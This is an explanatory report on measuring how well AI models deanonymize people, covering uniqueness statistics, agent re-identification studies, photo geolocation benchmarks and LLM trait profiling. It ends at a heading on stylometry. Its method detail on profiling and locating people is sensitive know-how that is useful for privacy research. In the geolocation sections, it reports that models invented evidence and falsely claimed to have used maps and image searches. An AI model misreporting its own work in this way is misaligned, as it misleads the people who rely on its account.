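# Evaluating AI capability for attribution and deanonymization from public information

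## What it means to identify someone from public information

Deanonymization means establishing which real person an anonymous or pseudonymous record belongs to. One of its best-known cases began in the summer of 2006, when the American internet company AOL put a sample of its customers' web searches on a public research site. The file covered March to May of that year and held 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2006) to the US Federal Trade Commission. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, the "AnonID", and sorted the searches by it. The file also gave the time of each query to the second and, where the customer had clicked on a result, the domain of the website.

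Three months of searches logged under one number can reveal a person's town, illnesses, hobbies and the surname of half the family, even if a single search for a plumber in a small town reveals little about who typed it. In *Internet Company's Publication of Search Logs Exposes Customers' Private Lives*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed to AOL customers who had searched for their own names, cities or neighborhoods. Newspaper reporters traced one numbered customer within days by checking her searches against telephone listings. Naraine (2006) reported in *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill* that AOL took the file down after about a week and called the release a "screw-up" and an innocent attempt to reach out to academics. Other sites had copied the file before AOL removed it.

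The reporters worked the way investigators do in open-source intelligence (OSINT), establishing facts from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, photographs, registries and satellite images. Public information here means anything that anyone can query or buy without breaking into a system, even if its subject didn't mean it to be found, as AOL's customers plainly did not. AI models can now do much of this work, and judging how well they do it requires separating the several achievements that the word "identify" covers.

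### One forum user, several tasks

A hypothetical forum user, tramline7, posts a photograph of the view from a window, showing a church tower and a tram stop with a ridge of hills behind them. The user also complains at length about night shifts and a broken centrifuge.

A reader might guess from the complaints that tramline7 works in a hospital laboratory. This is attribute inference, which means guessing a trait, such as job, age or home city, from text or images that do not state it. The guess is only about the trait, which hundreds of people in the same city may share. A method that guesses correctly eight times in ten could be good enough for an advertiser, but it would not justify accusing anyone.

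The photograph calls for geolocation, which means estimating where someone took a picture from what it shows. The tower's alignment with the ridge may place the camera on one side of one street, and the natural measure of success is the distance between the estimated and true locations, in meters or kilometers. Even a perfect answer gives only the location of the camera, and tramline7 may have taken the picture at a friend's flat or copied it from someone else.

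Suppose an account on a running site uses the same odd turns of phrase and stops posting in the same weeks. Concluding that one person owns both accounts is called linkage, and it doesn't require knowing the person's name. Resemblance alone isn't enough evidence, since two night workers in the same city will have plenty in common anyway. Deanonymization also names the person, so the evidence has to rule out everyone else. If the laboratory has forty people on the night shift, a description that fits all of them isn't enough to identify one.

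Once someone has a name, they can compile a dossier, a report on one person assembled from many public sources. It might list the person's employer, address, relatives and old usernames. Every entry has to be true and about the right person. If nine entries are correct and the tenth is a namesake's bankruptcy, the dossier contains a serious error, which would not affect a score based only on whether the name was right.

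Attribution assigns a text or an incident to whoever is responsible for it. If somebody leaks the hospital's patient records and suspicion falls on tramline7 because of the complaints, knowing who owns the account does not show who leaked the records. That takes evidence about the leak. Even an ordinary post may not have been written by the account's owner. The World Privacy Forum noted that more than one person may have used each AOL account, so naming the account holder would not show who typed a given search.

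### Why a few facts are enough

Suppose tramline7's city has one million inhabitants. One in 1,000 works in a hospital laboratory, one in 20 lives in the district with that view, and one in 50 is a keen distance runner. If the traits are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the odds of another, their shares multiply:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1

The job narrows the candidates to 1,000 people, adding the district narrows them to 50, and adding the running leaves one. None of the three facts is secret, and none comes close to identifying anyone by itself.

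That "one" is an average, and the actual number of people who fit may be larger. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives formulas that account for this. If a randomly drawn person has the combination of traits with probability p, then in a population of n, the chance that someone who has it is the only one is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For tramline7, that is about 37%. The chance of picking the right person is higher, about 63%, because a searcher who finds two people who fit and guesses between them will still be right half the time. A fourth independent trait that one person in 20 has would raise the two figures to about 95% and 98%.

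The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the traits are independent. Laboratory staff may well live near the hospital, and if half of them live in that district, the job and the district together leave 500 people, and adding the running leaves ten. Correlation can also make a combination rarer than the calculation suggests. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) warned that the rarity of a combination can't be inferred from the rarity of its parts. Its example was a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community, where fewer than twelve residents were under 65, so an ordinary age such as 40 comes close to identifying someone.

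Sweeney's paper also contains one of the field's most quoted figures. Using summaries of the 1990 US census, she estimated that five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth were likely to single out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. The share fell to 53% with town instead of postcode, and to 18% with county. The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she bought for twenty dollars, shows why the three fields single out so many people. Five postcodes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, and the city had only 54,805 voters. The list also included names and addresses. Hospital records that states shared without names often included the same three fields, so anyone with both could match names to diagnoses.

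The 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006) redid the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle was not certain what caused the gap, but suspected the coarse age bands in the 1990 postcode data. Either figure means that most Americans can be singled out. The precision of the facts can matter as much as the number of them. When Golle replaced the full date of birth with just the year, the share fell to 0.2%, and the median person under 50 was in a group of about 200 people with the same details.

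People can also be identified from their movements. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which located each person to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four such points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser gave little protection, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. At that rate, records ten times coarser keep about four-fifths of their uniqueness.

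The 95% figure may not carry over to other data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen. Critics also argued that such results come from small datasets, and one of them, El Emam, put the share at about 1% for some 20 million people. To test this objection, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured how uniqueness declined as they enlarged a sample to one million people. They then used a model to extend the curve to 60 million, where they estimated that four points would still single out 93%. Their mathematical lower bound is only 22% for four points, but 87% for five. They also found that El Emam's estimate was low because the method behind it assumes that everyone who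 is not unique has exactly one perfect double, the most reassuring assumption the data allow.

All these percentages count people whose record is unique. To identify one of them, someone still has to know the outside facts, such as the four places and times, and connect them to a name. A published dataset is also often only a sample. Rocher and colleagues imagine an insurer that releases the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers. An employer finds one record that fits an employee, and the insurer replies that the employee may not be in the sample and the record could belong to another customer. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) accepts this argument, but says that the match is an identification if the searcher knows that the person is in the sample and knows the facts that make the record unique. Each further fact that fits also makes a coincidence less likely. Sweeney picked out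 the medical record of a governor of Massachusetts by postcode, sex and birth date, and Rocher and colleagues calculate that she had a 77% chance of being right. If the record had also included his number of children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Matching a record requires a candidate pool, the set of people or accounts that the search covers. Say a system searches a pool of named profiles for the owners of 100 forum accounts. The pool contains the owners of 80 of these accounts, so the match rate is 80%. The system names the right person for 40 of those 80 and abstains on the other 40, meaning it gives no answer because the evidence is too weak. Of the 20 accounts whose owners are not in the pool, it abstains on 18 and names the wrong person for 2.

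Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct, here 40 of 42, or 95%. Recall is the share of identifiable targets that the system correctly identifies, here 40 of 80, or 50%. A system can raise its precision by requiring more evidence before it names someone, but this usually lowers its recall.

Suppose the same system is run on a different set of 100 accounts, only 10 of which have an owner in the pool. It still finds half of those owners, or 5 people, and still names a wrong person for one in ten of the other accounts, or 9. Recall stays at 50%, but most of the names it gives are now wrong, and precision drops to 5 of 14, or 36%.

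In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers and had an AI system try to re-identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and abstained on nearly all the others, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Every user had a profile to find, which is the most favorable condition for such a test.

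Identification also gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, because each added person might resemble the target. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for this decline in accuracy. In its example, a technique that picks the right person 99% of the time among 100 candidates and 80% of the time among 1,000 is forecast to do so about 21% of the time among 10,000. Across 476 measured accuracy curves, forecasts for pools ten times larger had a typical error of about five percentage points. High accuracy among a hundred people is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy across a city's population.

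### What the models do

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text, so a user can ask it where tramline7's tower stands. An agent is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as web search. It reads the material, forms a guess, looks for pages that would support the guess and revises it based on what it finds.

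Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, ran such an agent on the AOL logs. They kept histories of more than 200 queries that contained hints of a location, and removed those in which users had searched for their own names or pasted in a résumé. From the rest they chose 40 with repeated references to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent, built on Google's Gemini, drew a rough profile from each history and then searched the web for someone who fitted it. In 10 cases it found a name that the researchers could corroborate by hand from public evidence. In one of these, the cues were a specialized profession, some local institutions and a taste for certain venues. Many people fitted each cue, but only one person in public records fitted them all.

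Ten out of forty is not a recall figure, because the researchers had picked promising histories, nobody knows how many of the forty people were findable, and no list of true names exists to check against. The result does show that the agent could do such work without the purpose-built software that earlier efforts needed, such as the Netflix Prize attack on anonymous film ratings. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for their agent. They see the drop in cost, more than any new skill, as the threat to practical obscurity, the protection people have because their scattered traces are costly to find and combine.

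### Inference, memory and private data

A model can produce the right name without inferring it. If a web page printed tramline7's legal name beside the username, and that page was in the model's training text, the model may repeat the name without using the clues about the tram stop and the centrifuge. Researchers call this memorization. An agent with access to the hospital's staff database could also look the name up, but it would be using private data. Ko and colleagues point out that research on the privacy of language models has concentrated on memorized training data, and that separate work studies what agents expose from document stores and saved memories.

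A developer can filter personal pages out of the training text, and a hospital can restrict access to its database, but neither remedy prevents inference from public traces. Each clue may be harmless on its own, and the conclusion may be absent from every source.

The routes are harder to separate in an experiment. The AOL logs have circulated online since 2006, along with much commentary on particular users, and a model may have seen some of this material in training. Ko and colleagues removed the histories that directly revealed their owners and checked each name against public evidence. Such a check supports the name but cannot show whether the agent reasoned its way there or partly remembered. An agent with web access may also find a page that states who owns an account, in which case a correct name from a public source shows only that the agent can search.

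## Finding where a photograph was taken

Phones often store GPS coordinates in an image file's EXIF metadata, which anyone with the original file can read. Geolocation deals with the harder case, in which the coordinates are missing and the location has to be worked out from the picture alone. In tramline7's view from the window, the available clues are the tower, the tram stop and the hills.

An answer may be a country, a city, a street or an address, and researchers usually express these levels as distances from the true location. *VeilLens* (2026), a study of ways to protect photographs from being located, uses 100 km for a region, 10 km for a city, 5 km for a neighborhood, 1 km for a street and 0.5 km for a block. These distances are less precise than their labels suggest. The 1 km radius used for a street covers about 3 square kilometers, which in a city includes dozens of streets.

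Suppose tramline7's city has 3,000 people per square kilometer. An estimate accurate to within 10 km leaves about 940,000 people, nearly the whole city. Within 1 km it leaves about 9,400, and if one person in 1,000 works in a hospital laboratory, about nine of them do. Within 100 meters it leaves about 94, roughly one apartment building. A stalker or burglar therefore gains most when the estimate narrows from a neighborhood to a building. Coarser estimates can still endanger someone who has moved away to escape a violent partner, because the name of the new city may be all the partner needs to find them. *VeilLens* counts any estimate within 10 km as a failure of privacy.

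### From matching photographs to reading them

A retrieval system compares the picture with a database of photographs with known locations, and returns the location of the closest match. IM2GPS, from 2008, worked this way. Later systems use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists, and some add a language model that weighs up the best matches. Retrieval can be accurate to a few meters if the database holds another picture of the same building. If the database has no pictures of the street, the system returns the location of the most similar street it does have.

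Classification systems divide the map into cells and learn to pick the one where a photograph was taken. The best known, *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2024), was trained on about 100,000 Street View samples and had 2,203 cells. If those cells divided the Earth's land evenly, each would be about the size of Latvia, so picking the right one gives only a rough location. PIGEON then searched clusters of known locations for the one that best fitted the picture and moved its estimate there.

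A general vision-language model can use the same kinds of clue that people use to locate a photograph, without a photo database or a grid. The clearest account of those clues comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a Street View image was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected written explanations from three expert players. One player started from double yellow lines on a road, which are common in the Americas. Wooden and concrete electricity poles standing together suggested Argentina. Dry vegetation and a ridge to the east fitted the mountains of Córdoba, and the angles of the ridge and the road then pointed to one provincial route.

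Models rely heavily on writing and traffic infrastructure. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the explanations given by OpenAI's o3 often mentioned signs, lanes and traffic lights, but mentioned vegetation, climate and terrain comparatively little. Some models can crop and enlarge parts of an image, which could help them pick up small details that may be lost when a model shrinks the picture before processing it. The experts in *GeoRC* often relied on details only a few pixels wide, such as snow poles far down a road.

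Web search lets a model check its guesses. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the chatbot Perplexity correctly identified a news photograph of a flooded street as Valencia in October 2024. Perplexity noted a Spanish license plate, southern European stonework and muddy brown water, then searched for floods that matched. Grok, xAI's chatbot, noted many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and answered Venice, Italy.

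### How close the newest models get

In October and November 2026, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, tested two current models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave each model a picture and asked for coordinates. On 4,536 photographs from the sharing site Flickr, the share of answers within each distance was as follows:

| Distance from the true location | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
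|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 m | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| 1 km | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| 25 km | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| 200 km | 54.9% | 40.3% |
| 2,500 km | 81.8% | 71.3% |

Gemini placed about one in four photographs within 1 km of where they were taken, and one in thirteen within 100 meters. For nearly one in five, it was off by more than 2,500 km or gave no valid answer.

These photographs have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Jiang and colleagues looked for answers that reproduced the recorded coordinates and found few. Only 8 of Gemini's 342 answers within 100 meters matched the true position to four decimal places. Gemini is therefore unlikely to have been reproducing memorized coordinates, although it could still have seen a photograph with a caption that named the place.

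The models did worse on OpenStreetView-5M, a collection of street-level pictures from around the world. Gemini named the right country for 66% of 5,000 pictures and GPT-6.1 Sol for 58%. Gemini placed 348 pictures (7%) within 1 km, but this overstates how well it locates pictures from scenery, because 274 of the 5,000 had their GPS coordinates printed on the image. If Gemini read all of those correctly, it placed only 74 of the remaining pictures (1.6%) within 1 km. The effect is clearer in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which placed 4.4% of pictures within 1 km and only 4.9% within 25 km, as you would expect from a model that reads coordinates and otherwise guesses badly.

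The same study explains why earlier rankings put specialist systems ahead of general models. In four of the five benchmarks it audited, 56% to 98% of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the data that specialist systems train on or search. One photographer's pictures tend to share a camera, shooting habits and a region, so a system can find the place by recognizing the photographer. Jiang and colleagues separated the two sets so that no photographer appeared in both. On the street-level pictures, the country accuracy of PLONK, the leading specialist system, then fell from 73% to 47%. On the Flickr pictures, the share that GeoRanker placed within 1 km fell from 33% to 12%, while removing equally many pictures at random lowered it to 25%. The two general models, which don't search such a database, kept their scores and took the top two places on both benchmarks.

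A general model is now the stronger tool for locating a stranger's photograph. The photographer effect is a flaw in the tests, but a searcher could also exploit it. GeoRanker beat Gemini by six percentage points at 1 km when the database held other pictures by the same photographer, and trailed it by nine when the database held none. Someone who has posted hundreds of geotagged pictures from one account has therefore supplied the material a retrieval system needs.

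Neither model is its developer's most capable, and stronger ones may well do better, though size and recency have been poor predictors of this skill. On the street-level pictures, for example, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version.

### What a high GeoGuessr score hides

Many AI tests borrow their scoring from GeoGuessr, which awards up to 5,000 points for a guess:

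score = 5000 · exp(−d / 1492.7)

Here d is the distance in kilometers between the guess and the true location. A guess 1 km off earns 4,997 points, one 10 km off earns 4,967, one 100 km off earns 4,676, and one 1,000 km off earns about half the maximum. This scoring suits a game played across the whole planet, where the usual difficulty is finding the right country. But reducing the error from 10 km to 1 km, which cut the candidates from 940,000 people to 9,400 in the example above, adds only 30 points.

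A model can score higher on average but do worse at close range. On the street-level pictures, PLONK with its original training data averaged 3,589 points, ahead of Gemini's 3,284. But PLONK placed none of the 5,000 pictures within 1 km of their true locations, while Gemini placed at least 74 that closely without help from printed coordinates.

Results of matches between people and models have the same weakness. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described a five-round contest in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player. Patterson guessed closer in three rounds, but o3 won on points because it was much closer in the other two.

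The share of guesses within fixed distances of the true location is more useful, as is the median error. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* charts both for its Claude models on 6,000 photographs. Breaking results down by type of scene helps too. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* describes a benchmark with separate sets for cities, countryside and user-uploaded photographs, although it also scores answers by distance and country.

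### Different pictures, very different results

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of models, testing 25 of them on four sets of pictures. GPT-4.1 was the best overall at locating pictures to within a short distance. It placed 61% of pictures within 1 km of their true location on a set chosen to resemble social media posts, but only 23% and 19% on two sets of Flickr photographs. On 500 street-level pictures from OpenStreetView-5M, it placed 12% within 100 km. About 85% of the pictures in the social media set contain writing, which a model can often use to work out the location.

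The 61% is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk for a photograph taken outside a named café, but not for one of an empty road. Results on road photographs have since improved. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 16% of its sample from the same collection within 25 km of the true location, a quarter of the earlier distance, though the printed coordinates account for part of that result.

Such comparisons are harder to interpret because models sometimes don't answer. In the study by Grainge and colleagues, o3 had the highest average city accuracy, 41%, but came within 1 km on only 37% of the social media pictures. It gave no usable location for about a third of all pictures, and these count as misses. A low score can therefore reflect a developer's rules on locating people as much as a lack of skill.

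Li and colleagues built IMAGEO-Bench to examine regional bias and cost as well as accuracy. Its main set has 6,152 street scenes from 396 cities, after the researchers removed pictures without clear clues. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 92% of them and had a median error of 4.2 km. Its mean error was 216 km, because a minority of guesses were very far off. Someone who uses such a model on a single photograph can't tell whether its guess is one of these, and the model's stated confidence is a weak guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported higher confidence than o3, although their accuracy was similar.

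Running Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 photographs would have cost less than six dollars, or about half a cent per picture. At that price, almost anyone can afford bulk searches, including searches of pictures nobody would have paid an expert to look at.

Accuracy also depends on where the photograph was taken. The best models in IMAGEO-Bench identified the country almost perfectly for pictures from North America, Russia and Australia, but were less accurate for less well-represented places. Li and colleagues suspect that training data explain the pattern. If they are right, people in heavily photographed countries face more privacy risk, and investigators get less reliable help with pictures from less photographed countries.

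Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, found an even larger gap. They collected 310 pictures from English- and Chinese-language videos in which people work out a location step by step. Among the pictures that called for coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search came within 1 km on 66% of the YouTube pictures, which are mostly European and American, and on 6% of the Bilibili pictures, which are mostly Chinese. The gap can't be attributed to region alone, because Bilibili's video makers may prefer harder puzzles, and the 6% is three pictures out of 47. The videos are also public and reveal the locations, so a model might have found some answers in its training data or through a search.

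The same benchmark gives the best evidence on whether web search helps. On the YouTube pictures, web search raised the share of answers within 1 km from 51% to 64% for GPT-5 and from 27% to 53% for o4-mini, but left o3's almost unchanged. In a separate task, the models had to choose between four countries, usually neighbors, for each of 500 panoramas. Web search lowered accuracy on this task by 1.7% on average, and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. A search needs something to look up, such as a shop name, and a plain landscape has nothing like that. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium improved the street-level answers, but raising it further to high did not.

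### The alarm of 2025 and Bellingcat's trials

This capability became widely known in April 2025, when ChatGPT users began posting locations that o3 and o4-mini had worked out from their pictures. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) cites an example in which ChatGPT correctly identified a library in Australia. OpenAI confirmed that the models could do this, according to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*.

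Journalists who tried locating photographs with AI got mixed results. TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT* reports that o3 spent more than two minutes on a photograph of a resort in Antigua, then named the right island but chose a bay on the opposite side. Antigua is only about 14 miles across, so the guess would still have scored more than 4,900 points in GeoGuessr.

Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, which has long located photographs by hand, was calmer. In a comment Willison quoted that month, he said the models had improved dramatically since 2023 and compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one. The work goes faster, but someone still has to check the result.

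In June 2025, Bellingcat gave 25 of its own travel photographs to each of 20 models and compared the results with Google Lens, an image search tool that investigators already had. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the other models did worse. Much of what amazed and alarmed people in April was therefore already possible with a free search tool. However, image search only works if a similar image is online, while a model can also work on a view that nobody has published.

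Two months later Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models, leaving out five photographs it had published in the meantime and scoring each answer from 0 to 10. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's reprint of Bellingcat's article, reports that Google's AI Mode ranked first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the winner in June. One photograph showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most older models had named the right country but the wrong town, Scheveningen, which has a Ferris wheel on its pier. GPT-5's Thinking and Pro versions chose France, and only AI Mode identified Noordwijk.

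With only 20 photographs, a few lucky guesses could change the order, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. AI Mode ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research, which suggests that the search system around a model can matter as much as the model. Bellingcat's researchers lost access to the models that had worked best for them when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew its older models.

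### Right answers with invented reasons

The best models located photographs far more accurately than people in one study and came close to matching experts in another. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models had median errors below 300 km on Street View images, against a human median of more than 3,600 km. In *GeoRC*, which covers 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, three experts named the right country for 90% to 97% of their pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 91%, Gemini 3 Pro 90% and GPT-5 88%. The experts sometimes had extra help, such as the game's compass, so the small remaining gap may not reflect much difference in skill.

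The experts' explanations were much better than the models'. Talreja and colleagues had a language model compare each model's explanation, statement by statement, with an expert's explanation of the same scene, and score the agreement out of 100. Two experts' explanations scored only 57 on average when compared with each other, since good explanations can rest on different clues. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the models, at 44, although it named the right country for only 78% of the pictures. Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate about the location, but its explanations scored slightly lower, at 40.

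To test how well an explanation could score without the picture, the researchers also gave a language model only the country and city and had it invent the evidence. These explanations scored 18, while the small open-weight models in the test, which did see the pictures, scored between 22 and 29. The automatic grader typically differs from human graders by about 12 points on a single explanation. These errors partly cancel out over hundreds of scenes, but the 13-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts is still approximate.

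A low score may only mean that a model chose different clues from the expert, but the examples in *GeoRC* are more troubling. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine. It cited blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop that spelled the start of a nearby city's name, and claimed that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot. *GeoRC* uses this answer to illustrate invented evidence and false claims of tool use, as the model had no access to maps. According to the paper, models tend to jump to a conclusion and then produce reasons to fit it.

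Qian and colleagues found a similarly loose connection using a different method. Volunteers checked 861 visual clues in the study's pictures, and the researchers recorded which clues each model used. They weighted each clue by its Shapley value, the average improvement in the answer when that clue is added to each possible combination of the others. The correlation between using the important clues and answering correctly ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 across models. GPT-5's figure was low partly because it shows only a summary of its reasoning.

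Anyone who relies on such an explanation needs to check both whether the place is right and whether the stated evidence exists. The Ukrainian example shows that one can be true without the other. A correct location given for invented reasons can still be a useful lead, because a person can compare the photograph with maps and street imagery. But the explanation should not count as evidence until someone has found each clue in the photograph and checked that it indicates the location the model claimed. A claim to have confirmed the answer elsewhere is especially misleading because it looks like independent corroboration.

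In a test reported by Columbia Journalism Review, seven chatbots were given ten press photographs, and only 14 of 280 answers had the location, date and photographer all correct. Location was the easiest of the three to identify. In an extreme case, Microsoft's Copilot was given a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. Its answer described reading the file's metadata, running three image searches and consulting copyright records, then named the photographer as John Smith and the location as Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. A fact-checker could have identified all ten photographs fairly quickly with an ordinary image search, so a chatbot was the wrong tool for pictures that were already online. Previously unpublished conflict footage raises further verification problems, which belong with the attribution of incidents.

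### Interiors, homes and altered pictures

Indoor and rural photographs are much harder to locate. IMAGEO-Bench includes 2,929 pictures that visitors uploaded to Google Maps from restaurants, hotels, parks and similar places across the United States, many taken indoors. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right state for half of these, and its median error rose from 4.2 km to 150 km. In a statistical analysis of the street scenes, Li and colleagues found that nearly every model was more likely to name the correct city in urban and outdoor settings, while rural, natural and indoor settings made a correct answer less likely. The models labeled the scenes themselves, sometimes unreliably. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of the pictures, against about 42% for the other models.

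For personal safety, the most important case is an ordinary picture taken near someone's home, with no landmark and perhaps no writing. *Not Where You Think* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this case, with 525 outdoor photographs from six world regions. They include 150 residential scenes and 95 that center on people, and the researchers removed pictures that appeared to show landmarks. Results on these photographs are better evidence of how well AI can locate a doorstep selfie than results on travel photographs, where famous buildings and shop signs raise the average score.

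A low success rate per picture also protects people less than it seems to, because they post many pictures. If each picture had a 7.5% chance of being located to within 100 meters, as in the Flickr test, and the chances were independent, there would be a 79% chance of locating at least one of 20 pictures. The real chance is probably lower, since attempts to locate pictures of the same dull street tend to fail together. The searcher would still have to tell the one good answer from 19 bad ones, which would be easier if several answers clustered around the same block.

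Patterson also tested o3 on altered files, putting false GPS coordinates into some images and reminding the model to read them. In one case, o3 rejected coordinates in suburban Bangkok because the scene looked like the coffee-growing Andes. This is only one success against a crude fake, and a false location in a neighboring town would be much harder to catch.

Models are unreliable at recognizing generated pictures. Every chatbot in the Columbia Journalism Review test called at least one of the ten genuine press photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. Sometimes a chatbot accepted a screenshot of a picture as genuine but rejected the downloaded file, or the reverse.

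A generated image of a street has no real location, so the only correct response is to abstain. Standard benchmarks can't test whether a model would do this, because they only use pictures of real places and their instructions often forbid abstaining. Jiang and colleagues, for example, reused a prompt from earlier work that requires the model to give its best guess and forbids it to reply that it can't. A model that follows this prompt will give coordinates even for a street that doesn't exist.

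## Inferring traits and authorship from writing

Suppose tramline7 writes: "Fourth night in a row and the centrifuge has died again. Missed the tram up the hill, so walked home past all the first-years dragging suitcases. That was me in September 2019."

The post contains evidence in both its details (nights, a centrifuge, a tram and a date) and its style (short sentences that drop the word "I"). A formal version ("The centrifuge failed for a fourth consecutive night") would keep the facts but lose most of the stylistic evidence. Attribute inference uses the facts, while stylometry, the measurement of writing style, uses the wording. Language models use both, so it is often unclear how much each contributed to a correct answer.

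### From a post to a list of traits

To infer traits, a model connects each clue to general knowledge. A centrifuge that someone needs every night suggests a laboratory that never closes, which usually means a hospital. A tram and a hill together rule out most cities, and suitcases suggest a university at the start of the academic year. Most students start at 18 or 19, so someone who started in September 2019 would probably be 25 or 26 in late 2026.

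Any of these steps can go wrong. Doctoral students also run centrifuges at night, and a mature student who started in 2019 could now be 50. A careful system therefore keeps several possible values for each trait, assigns each a confidence and looks for posts that would help distinguish them, such as a complaint about mislabeled blood samples.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) introduced the use of general language models to infer traits from writing. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li et al., 2026) describes the method as a single step in which the model receives everything a user has written and picks the most likely value for each trait on a fixed list.

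Real accounts are harder to handle this way, because most posts say nothing personal and some contradict each other. Du and colleagues built a system called AutoProfiler that divides the work among four agents, modeled on the roles in criminal profiling:

- The Strategist decides what to do next and instructs the others.
- The Retriever collects the account's posts through the platform's official interface.
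- The Extractor proposes traits from a batch of ten posts, giving up to three values for each, the evidence and a confidence from 1 to 5.
- The Summarizer merges the new traits into the profile, removing duplicates and resolving contradictions.

The cycle repeats until no posts are left. The Strategist and the Summarizer carry forward only the compact profile, so the system can process more than 1,500 comments without exceeding a model's context window.

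AutoProfiler running on GPT-4 averaged 87% across eight traits on SynthPAI, a set of 300 invented users with known traits. Staab and colleagues' method averaged 78% with the same model. The gain was largest for occupation (95% versus 74%) and negligible for sex (94% versus 93%). Language models wrote the SynthPAI comments, which are much shorter than real ones, so these figures may not apply to real accounts.

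Du and colleagues also ran the system on 250 very active Reddit accounts, where it inferred an average of 86 traits per user. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 traits and accepted the 98% that had a confidence of 4 or 5. But they had no independent facts about the users, so their check shows only that the traits followed from the posts. If a user lied about living in Seattle, the inference that they lived there would still count as correct. Twitter accounts with known owners allow a better test. For 100 doctoral students, whose traits the researchers could compare with personal home pages, accuracy was 90%.

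Profiling one Twitter user took GPT-4 about 30 seconds and cost $0.59. Du and colleagues estimated that the same job would take a person about an hour and cost $30, which makes GPT-4 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper. These ratios are rough because the researchers did the human profiling themselves and assumed an hourly rate. The GPT-4 price is from June 2024, and newer models cost less.

### Why a correct trait is not an identification

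Many people can share a trait, so Du and colleagues tested how many fit a full set of inferred traits. They took the ten Reddit users who looked easiest to identify and entered each user's inferred traits into LinkedIn's search filters. Between one and five LinkedIn profiles remained for each user. Only one user matched a single profile, based on gender, location, education and occupation.

That match is probably right, because the user's inferred age and language also fit the profile. But nobody had the user's real name to check it against, and the real person may not be on LinkedIn. For the other nine users, picking one of the remaining profiles would have been a guess.

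More detailed traits narrow the search much further. For the same ten users, the traits inferred by Staab and colleagues' method left 37 to 89 profiles, while those found by a commercial tool for detecting personal information left 340 to 620. More writing also narrows the search. In a second test, users with fewer than 300 comments had about 88 possible matches, while users with more than 800 had about 10. Each group had only five users, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the trend fits the arithmetic of combining traits.

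### Measuring how someone writes

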